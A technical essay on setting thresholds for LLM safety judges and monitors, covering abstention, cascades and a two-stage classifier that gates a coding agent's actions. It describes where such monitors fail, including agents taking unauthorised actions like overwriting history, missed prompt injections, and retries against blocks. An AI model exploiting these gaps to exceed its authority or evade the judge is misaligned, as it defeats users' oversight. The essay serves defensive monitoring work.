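A judge may score each step of a conversation or an agent's task. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a single threshold for all steps and raises an alarm at the first step whose risk score crosses it. A sequence therefore passes only if its highest score stays below the threshold. The umbrella algorithm applies directly to that highest score, where n is now the number of unsafe sequences.

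Schirmer and colleagues calibrate the threshold either with conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds on average, or with an upper confidence bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ. Their bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, also works for losses that aren't binary, but it is slightly stricter than an exact binomial calculation. With 500 unsafe sequences and α and δ both at 5%, it would allow 14 of them below the threshold instead of 16.

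Their main experiments limit false alarms, and use three sets of data:

- **MATH** contains mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%, while another model scored each step of the solutions.
- **Anthropic Red Teaming** contains conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. The guard model Llama Guard scored the conversation after every turn.
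- **FineHarm** contains single exchanges. A small model that researchers had trained for this kind of data scored the answer as it grew.

The baseline was e-valuator, an earlier and more complicated monitor. It trains a separate model for every step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in failed sequences than in successful ones, and raises an alarm when the estimate is high enough. One version has a guarantee that holds at any step, and the other uses extra calibration data to set a less strict alarm level.

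Both single-threshold methods kept false alarms within the limit on all three datasets. The any-step version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions, probably because its guarantee assumes exact probabilities and it has to estimate them. The other version of e-valuator detected about as many failures on mathematics as the single threshold with the confidence bound, and it detected the most on the red-teaming conversations. The single thresholds detected the most on FineHarm. They also raised their alarms earlier on all three datasets, after about half of the sequence on mathematics.

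The scores mattered more than the choice of method. With the specially trained scorer on FineHarm, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers, but with Llama Guard on the red-teaming conversations they caught fewer than 80%. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step scores for Mistral's mathematics with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, the detection rate at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

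A safety judge needs the opposite limit, one on missed detections. Schirmer and colleagues show how to set it by applying the same two rules to unsafe sequences, but they test it only on mathematics. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. The guarantee does not depend on the subject, so it should carry over to harmful content. The false alarm rate there is unknown, and Llama Guard's results on the red-teaming conversations suggest that it might be too high to tolerate with such a scorer.

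An alarm at any step also counts as a detection in these tests, even if it comes after the harm. If an agent deletes a database at step 8 and the monitor raises an alarm at step 10, the sequence still counts as detected. For irreversible actions, the designer should score each calibration sequence by its highest risk up to the last step at which an alarm could still prevent the harm.

Schirmer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing tool for monitoring LLMs offers a guarantee on the missed-detection rate. But the statistical method is older. The umbrella algorithm gives the same guarantee for any score, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors that read a model's internal activations, notes that such thresholds predate LLM monitoring.

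Earlier work on LLMs came close. *Taming Variability* (2025) used conformal risk control to decide whether to release, withhold, regenerate or escalate an output within a risk budget. Such a budget limits P(pass | unsafe) only if the designer counts losses over unsafe items alone. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) limits the chance that a finished answer still contains a false statement, which is closer to a joint rate. Neither monitors an output step by step with a guaranteed miss rate, so the claim may be right in this narrow sense.

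It would not hold for tools that came later. Jawad and colleagues guarantee the missed-attack rate for single requests. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on both false alarms and missed detections for agents that work through many steps. Its monitor learns simple rules, such as the agent repeating an action and the tool failing again, and intervenes once enough evidence accumulates. In a test on software repairs by a small model, it saved 34% of the tokens but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. The failures in that test were unsuccessful repairs, not harmful actions.

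### Separate limits for levels of severity

A single α sets the same limit for all unsafe items, although deleting a customer database is much worse than sending a rude email. The simplest remedy is a separate limit for each level of severity, such as 1% for severe harm and 10% for moderate harm. As with different kinds of attack, the designer computes a threshold for each level and uses the lowest. The stricter limit for severe harm requires more examples, but severe examples are usually the hardest to find.

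A judge can also sort items into severity levels, so that a senior reviewer sees the severe ones and a cheaper process handles the rest. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this, based on hierarchical Neyman–Pearson classification. The method limits under-classification, which means placing an item in a less serious level than its true one, and each level has its own α and δ.

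With three levels (severe, moderate and safe), the classifier checks up to two thresholds in order. It labels an item severe if its score for severe harm reaches a threshold t₁. Otherwise, it labels the item moderate if a second score, which compares moderate harm with safe, reaches t₂. Items below both thresholds count as safe. The umbrella algorithm sets an upper limit for t₁ from the severe examples alone.

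Yang and colleagues set t₂ using only the moderate examples that score below t₁, and they relax the limit to match. Some moderate examples score above t₁, and the classifier cannot call those safe whatever t₂ is. Setting t₂ from all the moderate examples without relaxing the limit would therefore be stricter than necessary.

Suppose 300 of 500 moderate examples, or 60%, score below t₁, and the limit for moderate harm is 10% with δ at 5%. Because the 60% is only an estimate, the method adds a margin of 6.8 percentage points, which leaves a 1% chance that the true share is above 66.8%. The limit for the 300 remaining examples then rises to 10% divided by 66.8%, or about 15%, and the method subtracts the 1% from δ, which leaves 4%. The designer can now run the umbrella algorithm on the 300 examples with these two values.

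The two thresholds affect each other, so the strictest or loosest permitted t₁ does not always give the fewest other errors. The software tries a grid of values for t₁, computes the highest permitted t₂ for each, and keeps the pair with the fewest other errors on separate data.

This definition of error may be stricter than the designer of a safety judge needs. A severe item that the judge labels moderate counts against the 1% limit even if the judge blocks it. If both levels lead to a block and the designer cares only about what passes, the lower of two ordinary thresholds is enough. The hierarchical method is worth its extra complexity when assigning the wrong level causes harm, for example because an automatic process would approve an item labeled moderate that a person would have stopped.

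## Adding a block threshold and counting the abstentions

A judge with only a pass threshold has to block everything it does not pass. In the simulation with bell curves two standard deviations apart, even a designer who knew the true distributions would have to block 36% of safe items to meet a 5% limit on false passes. With a second, higher threshold, the same judge can block 1% of safe items and abstain on 35%. The pass threshold stays the same, so the false-pass rate does not change.

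### Two limits and three zones

The designer sets the block threshold by applying the umbrella algorithm to safe examples, with the order of the scores reversed. Let β be the highest false-block rate allowed. The designer sorts the safe calibration scores from highest to lowest and uses the k-th highest as the block threshold, where k comes from the same binomial formula with β in place of α. At most a share α of unsafe items then fall in the pass zone, and at most a share β of safe items fall in the block zone. The judge abstains on items that score between the two zones.

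An abstention counts as neither an unsafe approval nor a wrongful block, so a judge that always abstains meets the limits on both errors. A designer should therefore report the abstention rate alongside those limits.

Either threshold can come from an unlucky calibration set. For both limits to hold together with probability 1 − δ, each needs a smaller failure chance η. The safe and unsafe calibration items are separate samples, so the chance that both limits hold is (1 − η)², which gives

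η = 1 − √(1 − δ).

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses this split by default. With δ at 5%, η is 2.53%, barely more than the 2.5% from halving δ. With 500 unsafe items and α at 5%, the designer may now let 15 of them fall below the pass threshold instead of 16. The designer also needs at least 72 unsafe items, up from 59.

An equal split makes little sense when unsafe examples are scarce and safe ones are plentiful. Giving 4.5% to the false-pass limit leaves about 0.5% for the false-block limit. The designer can then go back to letting 16 unsafe items fall below the pass threshold, and the minimum number of unsafe examples drops to 61. With 10,000 safe examples and β at 1%, the block threshold changes little, since about 75 safe examples may score above it, compared with about 80 under the equal split.

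Matching the observed error rates works even worse with two limits than with one. If each limit is exceeded half the time, at least one is exceeded about three quarters of the time. Rava and Gang tested a method of this kind on bell-curve data, and it exceeded at least one of the two limits in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, depending on how far apart the classes were.

### When the thresholds cross

If a judge separates the classes well, the pass threshold can be higher than the block threshold. With a pass threshold of 0.7 and a block threshold of 0.6, for example, an item that scores 0.65 qualifies for both verdicts, so the judge doesn't need to abstain. Any single threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 meets both limits, because lowering the pass threshold can only reduce false passes and raising the block threshold can only reduce false blocks.

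For a safety judge, the sensible choice is to use the lower value, 0.6, for both thresholds. This blocks the items in the gap and brings the false-pass rate below α without exceeding the false-block limit. The designer could also set a stricter α, since the judge can evidently meet one.

Some systems abstain in the gap instead. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) studies software that accepts a passport photograph, rejects it or asks for a retake. It asks for a retake when both labels are plausible and also when neither is. In a judge with one risk score, abstaining in the gap is unnecessary, and it means that making α stricter reduces abstention until the thresholds meet and then increases it.

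### The fewest abstentions for given limits

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove that if the judge knows each item's true probability of being unsafe, no other rule, however complicated, can meet the same two limits and abstain less often.

Sadinle and colleagues' classifier gives each item a set of plausible labels. For a safety judge, {safe} means pass, {unsafe} means block, and {safe, unsafe} means abstain. An unsafe item must receive the label "unsafe" with probability at least 1 − α, and a safe item must receive "safe" with probability at least 1 − β. Within these limits, they minimise the average number of labels per item. If every item has at least one label, this average is 1 plus the abstention rate, so minimising it also minimises abstention.

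The best classifier adds the label "unsafe" when p(unsafe | item) is at least t₁, and "safe" when p(safe | item) is at least t₂. Each threshold makes its own limit hold exactly. The two probabilities add to 1, so the judge passes an item when its probability of being unsafe is below t₁, blocks it when that probability is above 1 − t₂, and abstains in between.

The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma twice:

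1. The label "unsafe" has to cover a share 1 − α of unsafe items. Every safe item that also gets this label adds to the ambiguity, so the best region covers the required unsafe items and as few safe ones as possible.
2. By the lemma, that region consists of the items that are most common among unsafe items relative to safe ones.
3. The probability of being unsafe rises with this ratio. Its log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio plus the log-odds of the prevalence. A threshold on the probability therefore selects the same region.
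4. The same argument gives the best region for the label "safe".
5. Each region has to satisfy only its own limit, so the designer can choose both at once without a compromise.

In the earlier example with four kinds of output, with α at 5% and β at 2%, the judge passes A and B, which contain 5% of the unsafe items, and blocks D, which contains 2% of the safe ones. It abstains on C, which contains 8% of the safe items and 15% of the unsafe ones. Passing C would raise the false-pass rate to 20%, and blocking it would raise the false-block rate to 10%.

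The theorem assumes that every item is truly either safe or unsafe, and that no group of items scores exactly at a threshold. As with a single threshold, a real judge only needs to rank items in the order of their true probabilities. A bad ranking leads to more abstentions, but the limits still hold.

### Counting errors only among verdicts

Rava and Gang limit a different pair of rates. Their version of the false-pass rate is P(pass | unsafe and the judge gives a verdict), which leaves abstentions out of the denominator. They argue that a rule may otherwise make few errors because it rarely makes a decision. If a judge passes 5 of 500 unsafe items, blocks 375 and abstains on 120, its ordinary false-pass rate is 1%, and Rava and Gang's version is 5 in 380, or 1.3%.

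The rate among verdicts is never lower than the ordinary rate, so limiting it also limits the ordinary rate but requires more abstentions. In one of Rava and Gang's simulations, the two bell curves were two standard deviations apart, half the items belonged to each class, and both limits were 10%. With the distributions known, the best rule abstained on 19.4% of items. Limiting the ordinary rates to 10% instead would require abstaining on 13.6%.

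The gap is larger when the thresholds come from data. With 500 calibration items per class and δ at 5%, Rava and Gang's procedure abstained on 42.2% of items, while a pair of umbrella thresholds for the ordinary limits would abstain on about 22%. Part of the difference arises because their procedure is conservative. It broke its limits in at most 0.5% of runs at every separation they tested. For a safety judge, the ordinary rate is usually enough, because an unsafe item held for review has not been approved.

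### What strictness costs

A simple model shows how abstention grows as α becomes stricter. Suppose the scores of safe items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unsafe items follow the same curve shifted to mean d. A larger d means a better judge. Let Φ(x) be the share of the standard bell curve below x, and let z be the point that has a share α of that curve above it.

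A share α of unsafe items score below d − z, so this is the pass threshold. The share of safe items that pass is Φ(d − z). The judge blocks a share β of safe items, and abstains on the rest:

abstention on safe items = (1 − β) − Φ(d − z).

If the result is negative, the thresholds have crossed and the judge never needs to abstain. The table shows how often the judge abstains on safe items when β is 1%.

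| Limit α | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.6% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 35.1% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 61.8% | 24.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 85.2% | 52.6% | 17.1% |

The three judges have high AUCs (0.92, 0.98 and 0.998), but the one at 0.98 still abstains on a quarter of safe items when α is 1% and on more than half when α is 0.1%.

In the stream of 100,000 outputs, of which 500 are unsafe, the judge with d = 3 blocks 375 unsafe outputs and 995 safe ones, whatever the value of α. The numbers of approvals and abstentions depend on α.

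| Limit α | Unsafe, passed | Unsafe, abstained | Safe, abstained | Safe abstentions per unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 100 | 7,730 | 77 |
| 1% | 5 | 120 | 23,906 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 125 | 52,332 | 420 |

Lowering α from 5% to 1% prevents 20 unsafe approvals and adds about 16,200 abstentions on safe outputs. That is roughly 810 abstentions for each unsafe approval prevented. Lowering α again to 0.1% adds about 6,300 for each further unsafe approval prevented.

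Nearly all the abstentions are on safe outputs. With α and β both at 1%, the judge abstains on the same share of each class, so 1 in 200 abstentions is on an unsafe output, the same rate as in the whole stream. At 0.1%, unsafe outputs are rarer among the abstentions than in the stream, so a reviewer would find more of them by reading outputs at random than by reading abstentions. Of the outputs the judge blocks, 27% are unsafe.

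Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a strict limit depends on the lowest-scoring unsafe items, where this kind of model is least reliable. With d = 3 and α at 1%, if 1.5% of unsafe outputs score just like safe ones, abstention on safe items rises from 24% to 45%.

Measured abstention rates vary as widely as the table suggests. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, trained classifiers to abstain as little as possible with both error limits set at 5%. One version abstained on 1.7% of cases when diagnosing electric motors, 26% when identifying spinal disorders, and 45% when distinguishing nasal from oral vowels. Its error rates were close to the limits but sometimes slightly above them.

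### The same judge with an agreement target

The judge with d = 3 can meet a 99% agreement target without abstaining. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the single threshold with the fewest errors is 3.26, which gives 99.6% agreement. The table compares this single-threshold judge with the two-threshold judge, whose thresholds are 0.67 and 2.33.

| | 99% agreement | α = β = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs passed | 302 | 5 |
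| Unsafe outputs blocked | 198 | 375 |
| Unsafe outputs, abstained | 0 | 120 |
| Safe outputs blocked | 55 | 995 |
| Safe outputs, abstained | 0 | 23,906 |

Limiting false passes to 1% results in roughly 24,000 abstentions. The agreement target avoids them because it lets the judge pass 60% of unsafe outputs. A stricter single threshold would help only a little, because any threshold that passes less than about 27% of unsafe outputs blocks so many safe ones that agreement falls below 99%.

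The judge with two thresholds would fail the 99% agreement target. It gives about 76,000 verdicts and 1,000 are wrong, so people agree with only 98.7% of them. To reach the target, it would have to reduce its 995 false blocks, since its 5 false passes hardly affect the figure.

The agreement target requires few abstentions only because unsafe outputs are rare. If half of the outputs were unsafe, the same judge would have to abstain on 28% of them to reach 99% agreement among its verdicts. This may partly explain why symmetric targets appear to require many abstentions in benchmark results. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On 13 pooled datasets, this second model could accept only about 36% of the guard model Qwen3Guard's decisions without review at an error rate of 10%.

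The passport study found the same weakness in a symmetric guarantee. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova built a classifier for each of 14 photograph requirements and required its set of plausible labels to contain the true one 90% of the time. Calibrating on all photographs together met this target overall, but for one requirement the set contained the true label for only 37% of the violations. Calibrating each class separately raised the figure to between 89% and 92% for every requirement, and 10.4% of the decisions became requests for a retake.

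### Chow's cost rule

A rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 accounts for the loss from abstaining, which the limits α and β do not. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule's general form, in which the judge calculates the expected loss of each verdict and chooses the verdict with the lower loss, but abstains if even that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining.

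If both errors cost 1 and an abstention costs c, the judge abstains when the probability p of being unsafe is between c and 1 − c. With unequal costs, and c_review as the cost of an abstention, the judge should

- pass if p < c_review / c_pass,
- block if p > 1 − c_review / c_block,
- abstain in between.

If these thresholds cross, abstaining is never worth its cost, and the judge should use the single cost threshold for passing or blocking.

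Suppose a false pass is as bad as 100 false blocks, and a review is a tenth as bad as a false block. The judge then passes outputs with less than a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and blocks those above 90%. The table shows the results for the judge with d = 3, assuming it uses the true probabilities.

| Prevalence | False-pass rate | Abstention on safe items | Unsafe passes per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
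| 0.05% | 10.2% | 4.2% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 2.1% | 16.8% | 10 |
| 2% | 0.6% | 31.0% | 12 |

Chow's rule sends more outputs to review when unsafe outputs are common and fewer when they are rare, which keeps the number of unsafe approvals fairly steady. This is the efficient way to use a reviewing budget, but like the cost rule without abstention, it needs true probabilities, and therefore an up-to-date estimate of prevalence. If attackers multiply their attempts and the designer does not update the estimate, the threshold will be too loose, a problem that fixed limits avoid.

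Franc and colleagues also show that three ways of stating the problem lead to the same kind of rule. A designer can set a penalty for abstention, limit the average loss among verdicts and maximise their number, or fix the number of verdicts and minimise the loss. They point out that the penalty is hard to set when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as injuries and hours of work.

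A designer who has chosen α can use Chow's rule in reverse to find how costly that choice assumes an unsafe approval to be, relative to a review. At a prevalence of 0.5%, with d = 3 and α at 1%, an output at the pass threshold has a 1 in 2,375 chance of being unsafe. Sending it for review makes sense only if an unsafe approval costs at least 2,375 times as much as a review. If a review costs $2, the designer is putting the cost of an unsafe approval at about $4,750. The implied ratio is about 310 for α at 5%, and about 23,500 for α at 0.1%. If the implied cost seems absurd, that is a reason to change α.

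Abstention helps only if the judge abstains on the right items. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) scores software that predicts which chemical compounds are worth pursuing. A correct call earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 5, and an abstention loses 0.5 to account for a laboratory test. Across 1,000 decisions about the rarer class of compound, never abstaining scored −1,496, calibrating on both classes together scored −1,337, and calibrating each class separately scored +220. However, these scores leave out the extra tests on the common class, where nearly all of a safety judge's abstentions fall.

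Cost rules can also do better in practice when nobody needs a guarantee. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova tested Chow's rule and a two-threshold rule that weighted a missed violation ten times as heavily as a false alarm. At similar retake rates, both rejected fewer acceptable photographs than class-by-class calibration. But the two-threshold rule was hard to tune. In 27 of 70 attempts, no pair of thresholds on the grid came close enough to the intended retake rate, so the researchers used a fixed band instead.

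### A two-threshold judge to run

MAPIE, an open-source Python library, includes a short worked example that readers can run. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* judges whether answers contain claims that a reference text does not support, which it calls hallucinations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Load questions that each have one correct and one hallucinated answer, and give every answer a risk score. The example simulates the scores, so a user would substitute those of a real judge.
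2. Set aside 5% of the answers for calibration.
3. List candidate pairs of thresholds. The example tries 19 pairs.
4. State the targets: at least 85% of passed answers are correct, at least 80% of blocked answers are hallucinated, and the judge abstains on at most 20%, all with 90% confidence.
5. Let the library test every pair, and use the valid pair with the fewest abstentions.

Three pairs qualified, and the library chose thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50. On new answers, the judge abstained on 8.1%, while 92.9% of its passes and 87.3% of its blocks were right. Picking the pair that looked best on the calibration set gave a single threshold of 0.40 and no abstentions. That threshold also met the targets on new answers, but only 80.6% of its blocks were right, which left almost no margin on the block target.

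The example limits the unsafe share of passes, P(unsafe | pass), to 15%. This constrains the judge when half of the answers are hallucinated, but at a prevalence of 0.5% the judge could pass every answer and still meet the limit.

To limit the false-pass rate instead, a user can replace steps 3 to 5. The umbrella algorithm calculates the lower threshold from the hallucinated calibration answers and the upper one from the correct answers. The code passes answers that score exactly at the lower threshold and blocks those exactly at the upper one, so both comparisons must be made strict. For the simulated scores, limits of α = 5% and β = 1% correspond to true thresholds of about 0.37 and 0.78. With these thresholds, the judge would abstain on 24% of correct answers and 43% of hallucinated ones, before any margin for sampling error.

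### Ways to reduce abstention

The table ranks six changes by how much they reduce abstention on safe items in the bell-curve model. Unless the table gives other values, d is 3 and both limits are 1%. The calibration row uses the umbrella algorithm with δ at 5% for the pass threshold, and the other rows assume known distributions.

| Change | Before | After | Side effect per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
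| Better judge, d from 3 to 4 | 24% | 4% | None |
| Looser α, from 1% to 5% | 24% | 8% | 20 more unsafe passes |
| More unsafe calibration items, from 299 to 5,000 | 44% | 27% | About 2 more unsafe passes |
| Finer scores instead of whole numbers | 30% | 24% | 2 more unsafe passes, 377 more false blocks |
| Looser β, from 1% to 5% | 24% | 20% | 3,980 more false blocks |
| Rescaling that keeps the order of scores | 24% | 24% | None |

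Improving the judge has the largest effect and is the only change that substantially reduces abstention without allowing more errors. Kalan and colleagues achieved a gain of this kind on simulated telescope recordings. With both limits at 5%, an older method abstained on 60% of cases, and theirs abstained on 43% using the same data. In the bell-curve model, that is like raising d from about 1.3 to 1.7.

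Loosening β is a poor way to reduce abstentions, because every abstention it removes becomes a block. Collecting more unsafe examples removes only the margin for sampling error, so it can't bring abstention below 24%, the rate this judge would have even with perfect knowledge. For a team with only the minimum number of examples, however, that margin accounts for nearly half of all abstentions. Finer scores can matter far more than they do in the table if the original scores are extremely coarse, as with the reasoning guard that Na tested, whose scores were almost all 0 or 1.

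Checking many policies separately makes abstention much more common. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova required all 14 of their label sets to be right together, using a Bonferroni correction, the system asked for a retake of nearly every photograph. A safety judge that passes an output only if every policy check clears it does not need this correction for false passes, because an output that violates one policy can pass only if the check for that policy misses it, which happens at most a share α of the time. But abstentions still accumulate across checks. If 14 checks each clear 75% of safe outputs, independently of one another, only about 2% of safe outputs pass them all.

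## Combining judges in stages and handing cases to people

When a judge abstains, the case goes to another judge or a person. Some systems also send blocked items to a second judge, because most blocked items are safe when unsafe items are rare. In both cases, users face the errors of the whole chain, which can be much more frequent than those of any single judge in it.

### How errors combine

Suppose two judges have false-pass rates f₁ and f₂ and false-block rates b₁ and b₂. A designer can combine their verdicts in two ways:

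- **Both must block.** The chain blocks an item only if both judges block it. An unsafe item gets through if either judge passes it, so the chain's false-pass rate is at least the larger of f₁ and f₂, and at most f₁ + f₂. Its false-block rate is at most the smaller of b₁ and b₂.
- **Both must pass.** The chain passes an item only if both judges pass it. Its false-pass rate is at most the smaller of f₁ and f₂, but its false-block rate is at least the larger of b₁ and b₂, and at most b₁ + b₂.

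Neither rule requires running both judges on every item. The second judge can be run only on items the first blocks if blocking requires both to block, or only on items the first passes if approval requires both to pass.

Doctors combine diagnostic tests in the same two ways. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* gives formulas that multiply the error rates. If both judges must pass an item, the chain's false-pass rate is f₁f₂, and if both must block it, the rate is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂. These formulas hold only if the judges err independently. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that the combined rates can also be written in terms of the correlation between the tests. With ρ for the correlation between the two verdicts on unsafe items,

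P(both judges pass | unsafe) = f₁f₂ + ρ √[f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂)].

The table shows the chain's false-pass rate when each judge has a false-pass rate of 5%.

| Rule | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | Identical errors | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must block | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Both must pass | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% | 0% to 5% |

A designer who multiplies the two judges' rates of missing unsafe items expects one unsafe item in 400 to get past both. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, one in 38 gets past. Judges built on the same model, or given the same text to read, probably share many of their errors, so the designer should not claim the one-in-400 rate without testing the judges together.

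### One limit for the whole chain

The limit α has to apply to the whole chain, because two judges that each meet a 5% limit can form a chain that passes almost 10% of unsafe items. If an item is blocked only when both judges block it, one solution is to allow each judge a 2.5% limit and half of δ, the allowed chance of failure. The chain then meets a 5% limit whatever the correlation between the judges. But reducing both the limit and the failure chance from 5% to 2.5% raises the minimum number of unsafe items needed from 59 to 146, although both judges can use the same items. Splitting also makes the limits stricter than necessary when the judges make the same mistakes, because adding their error rates counts each shared mistake twice.

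It is usually better to calibrate the chain as if it were one judge:

1. Fix stage one, including its thresholds, using other data.
2. Run the chain on the unsafe calibration items.
3. Give each item one score. This is the lowest possible score if stage one passes the item, the highest possible if stage one blocks it for good, and stage two's risk score otherwise.
4. Apply the umbrella algorithm to these scores. The result is stage two's pass threshold.

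With 500 unsafe items and α and δ both at 5%, the algorithm allows at most 16 of them to be approved. If stage one approves 10, stage two may approve 6 more. If stage one approves 17, no stage-two threshold can bring the total back within the limit, because those items never reach stage two.

To set both thresholds together, the designer can instead give each item the lower of its two risk scores if blocking requires both judges to block, or the higher if approval requires both to pass the item. The scores first need a common scale, which the designer should also set using other data.

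When an item must pass two judges, testing each judge separately doesn't show how much adding the second one reduces unsafe approvals. If each judge is certified to have an unsafe-approval rate of at most 10%, the guarantee for the pair is also only 10%, even if their true combined rate is 1%. To claim a lower rate, the designer has to test the two judges together.

### The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode

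Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage chain that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead without the user's approval. The chain blocks an action only if both stages block it.

Many actions never reach the judge. Auto mode allows, without review, tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo with version control. It also keeps users' narrow permission rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. These exemptions are effectively an earlier stage, and any dangerous action they let through adds to the whole system's false passes. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python command. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had such rules,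 and another 5% allowed every shell command.

The judge reviews all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the judge to approve an action, and leaving out tool output keeps out instructions an attacker planted in a file or web page. However, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

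Anthropic tried giving the judge other inputs. It did worse on dangerous actions when it also saw the explanations and tool output. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

In stage one, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote the post) answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input in stage two, with an instruction to reason before deciding. Most actions clear stage one, which saves computing. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

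| | False blocks, ordinary actions | False passes, real unauthorised actions | False passes, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full chain | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Comparing the rows shows that stage two releases (8.5 − 0.4)/8.5, or about 95%, of the ordinary actions that stage one flagged. It also releases (17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6), or about 11%, of the flagged unauthorised actions and 4% of the flagged synthetic ones. The 11% is rough because the test set had only 52 real cases.

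Stage two is good at telling these groups apart, but it more than doubles the false-pass rate. In the example stream of 100,000 items, 500 of them unsafe, it would remove about 8,060 false blocks and add 52 unsafe approvals, a ratio of 155 to 1. If only 50 items were unsafe, the ratio would be about 1,560 to 1. Whether stage two is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous and how much harm an unsafe approval would do. Stage two couldn't help a designer who needed to keep the false-pass rate below 5%, because stage one alone passes 6.6% of unsafe items.

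Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history, but the judge may treat the request as permission to do so. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. More reasoning over the same evidence may even make this error more likely, because the model has more opportunity to find something that looks like approval.

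A separate check looks for planted instructions in tool output before the agent reads it. If it finds any, it warns the agent but doesn't block anything. An attack then has to get past both this check and the judge. They read different material, which helps make their errors less correlated.

### Letting the agent try again

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. If the judge blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

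Retries make false blocks much less disruptive, because a false block then usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions would contain at least one false block if errors were independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block.

Each retry gives an unsafe goal another chance to pass, so the limits on the number of blocks matter. Under these limits, the hardest decisions also go to the user, and the chain is then no more reliable than the user's review.

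### Guardrail cascades in 2026

Most published cascades aim to save computation by having a small guard model check every item and pass only the uncertain ones to a larger model. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guard models on 10 sets of harmful content. The models' scores differed from the observed frequencies by 6% to 28% on average, and rescaling the scores reduced this calibration error to below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a model with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less to run. If cost is proportional to model size, this saving implies that about a fifth of the items went to the larger model.

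On a test set that is half unsafe, a one-point drop in accuracy can mean a two-point rise in the share of unsafe items passed. The cascade also can't catch an unsafe item that the small model confidently passes, because that item never reaches the larger model. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same weakness in medicine, where a patient whose disease is missed by the first test doesn't get the second.

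Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, give an example of a confident error that an uncertainty rule misses. Their first judge is a probe that reads the internal activations of a small Llama model, and their second is Gemma-3-27B, which takes more compute. Both judge whether a conversation is high-stakes, which is not quite the same as unsafe. The probe wrongly rated a conversation low-stakes when a user asked how to damage someone's car. Gemma would have corrected the error, but the probe's confidence was so high that the conversation ranked only 100th of 128 for uncertainty. A rule that sent the most uncertain 20% of conversations to Gemma therefore didn't include it.

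Pona and colleagues instead train a second small probe to predict how much closer Gemma's score would be to the correct label than the safety probe's. This second probe sent the car conversation to Gemma and kept back a medical note that the safety probe had rated correctly and Gemma would have got wrong. When up to 35% of items could be sent to Gemma, this routing was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than routing by uncertainty. When a weak model replaced Gemma, the method stopped at about 35% of items even when it was allowed to send more, because further calls would have made the results worse.

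The method can guarantee either a maximum number of calls or a minimum accuracy for the whole chain. In one test, Pona and colleagues required 80% accuracy with δ set to 10% and repeated the calibration on 500 random splits.

| | Matching the observed error | Calibrated with a statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Splits that missed the accuracy target | 43.6% | 5.6% |
| Splits that produced a usable threshold | 99.2% | 66.0% |
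| Average share of items sent to Gemma | 20.8% | 45.2% |

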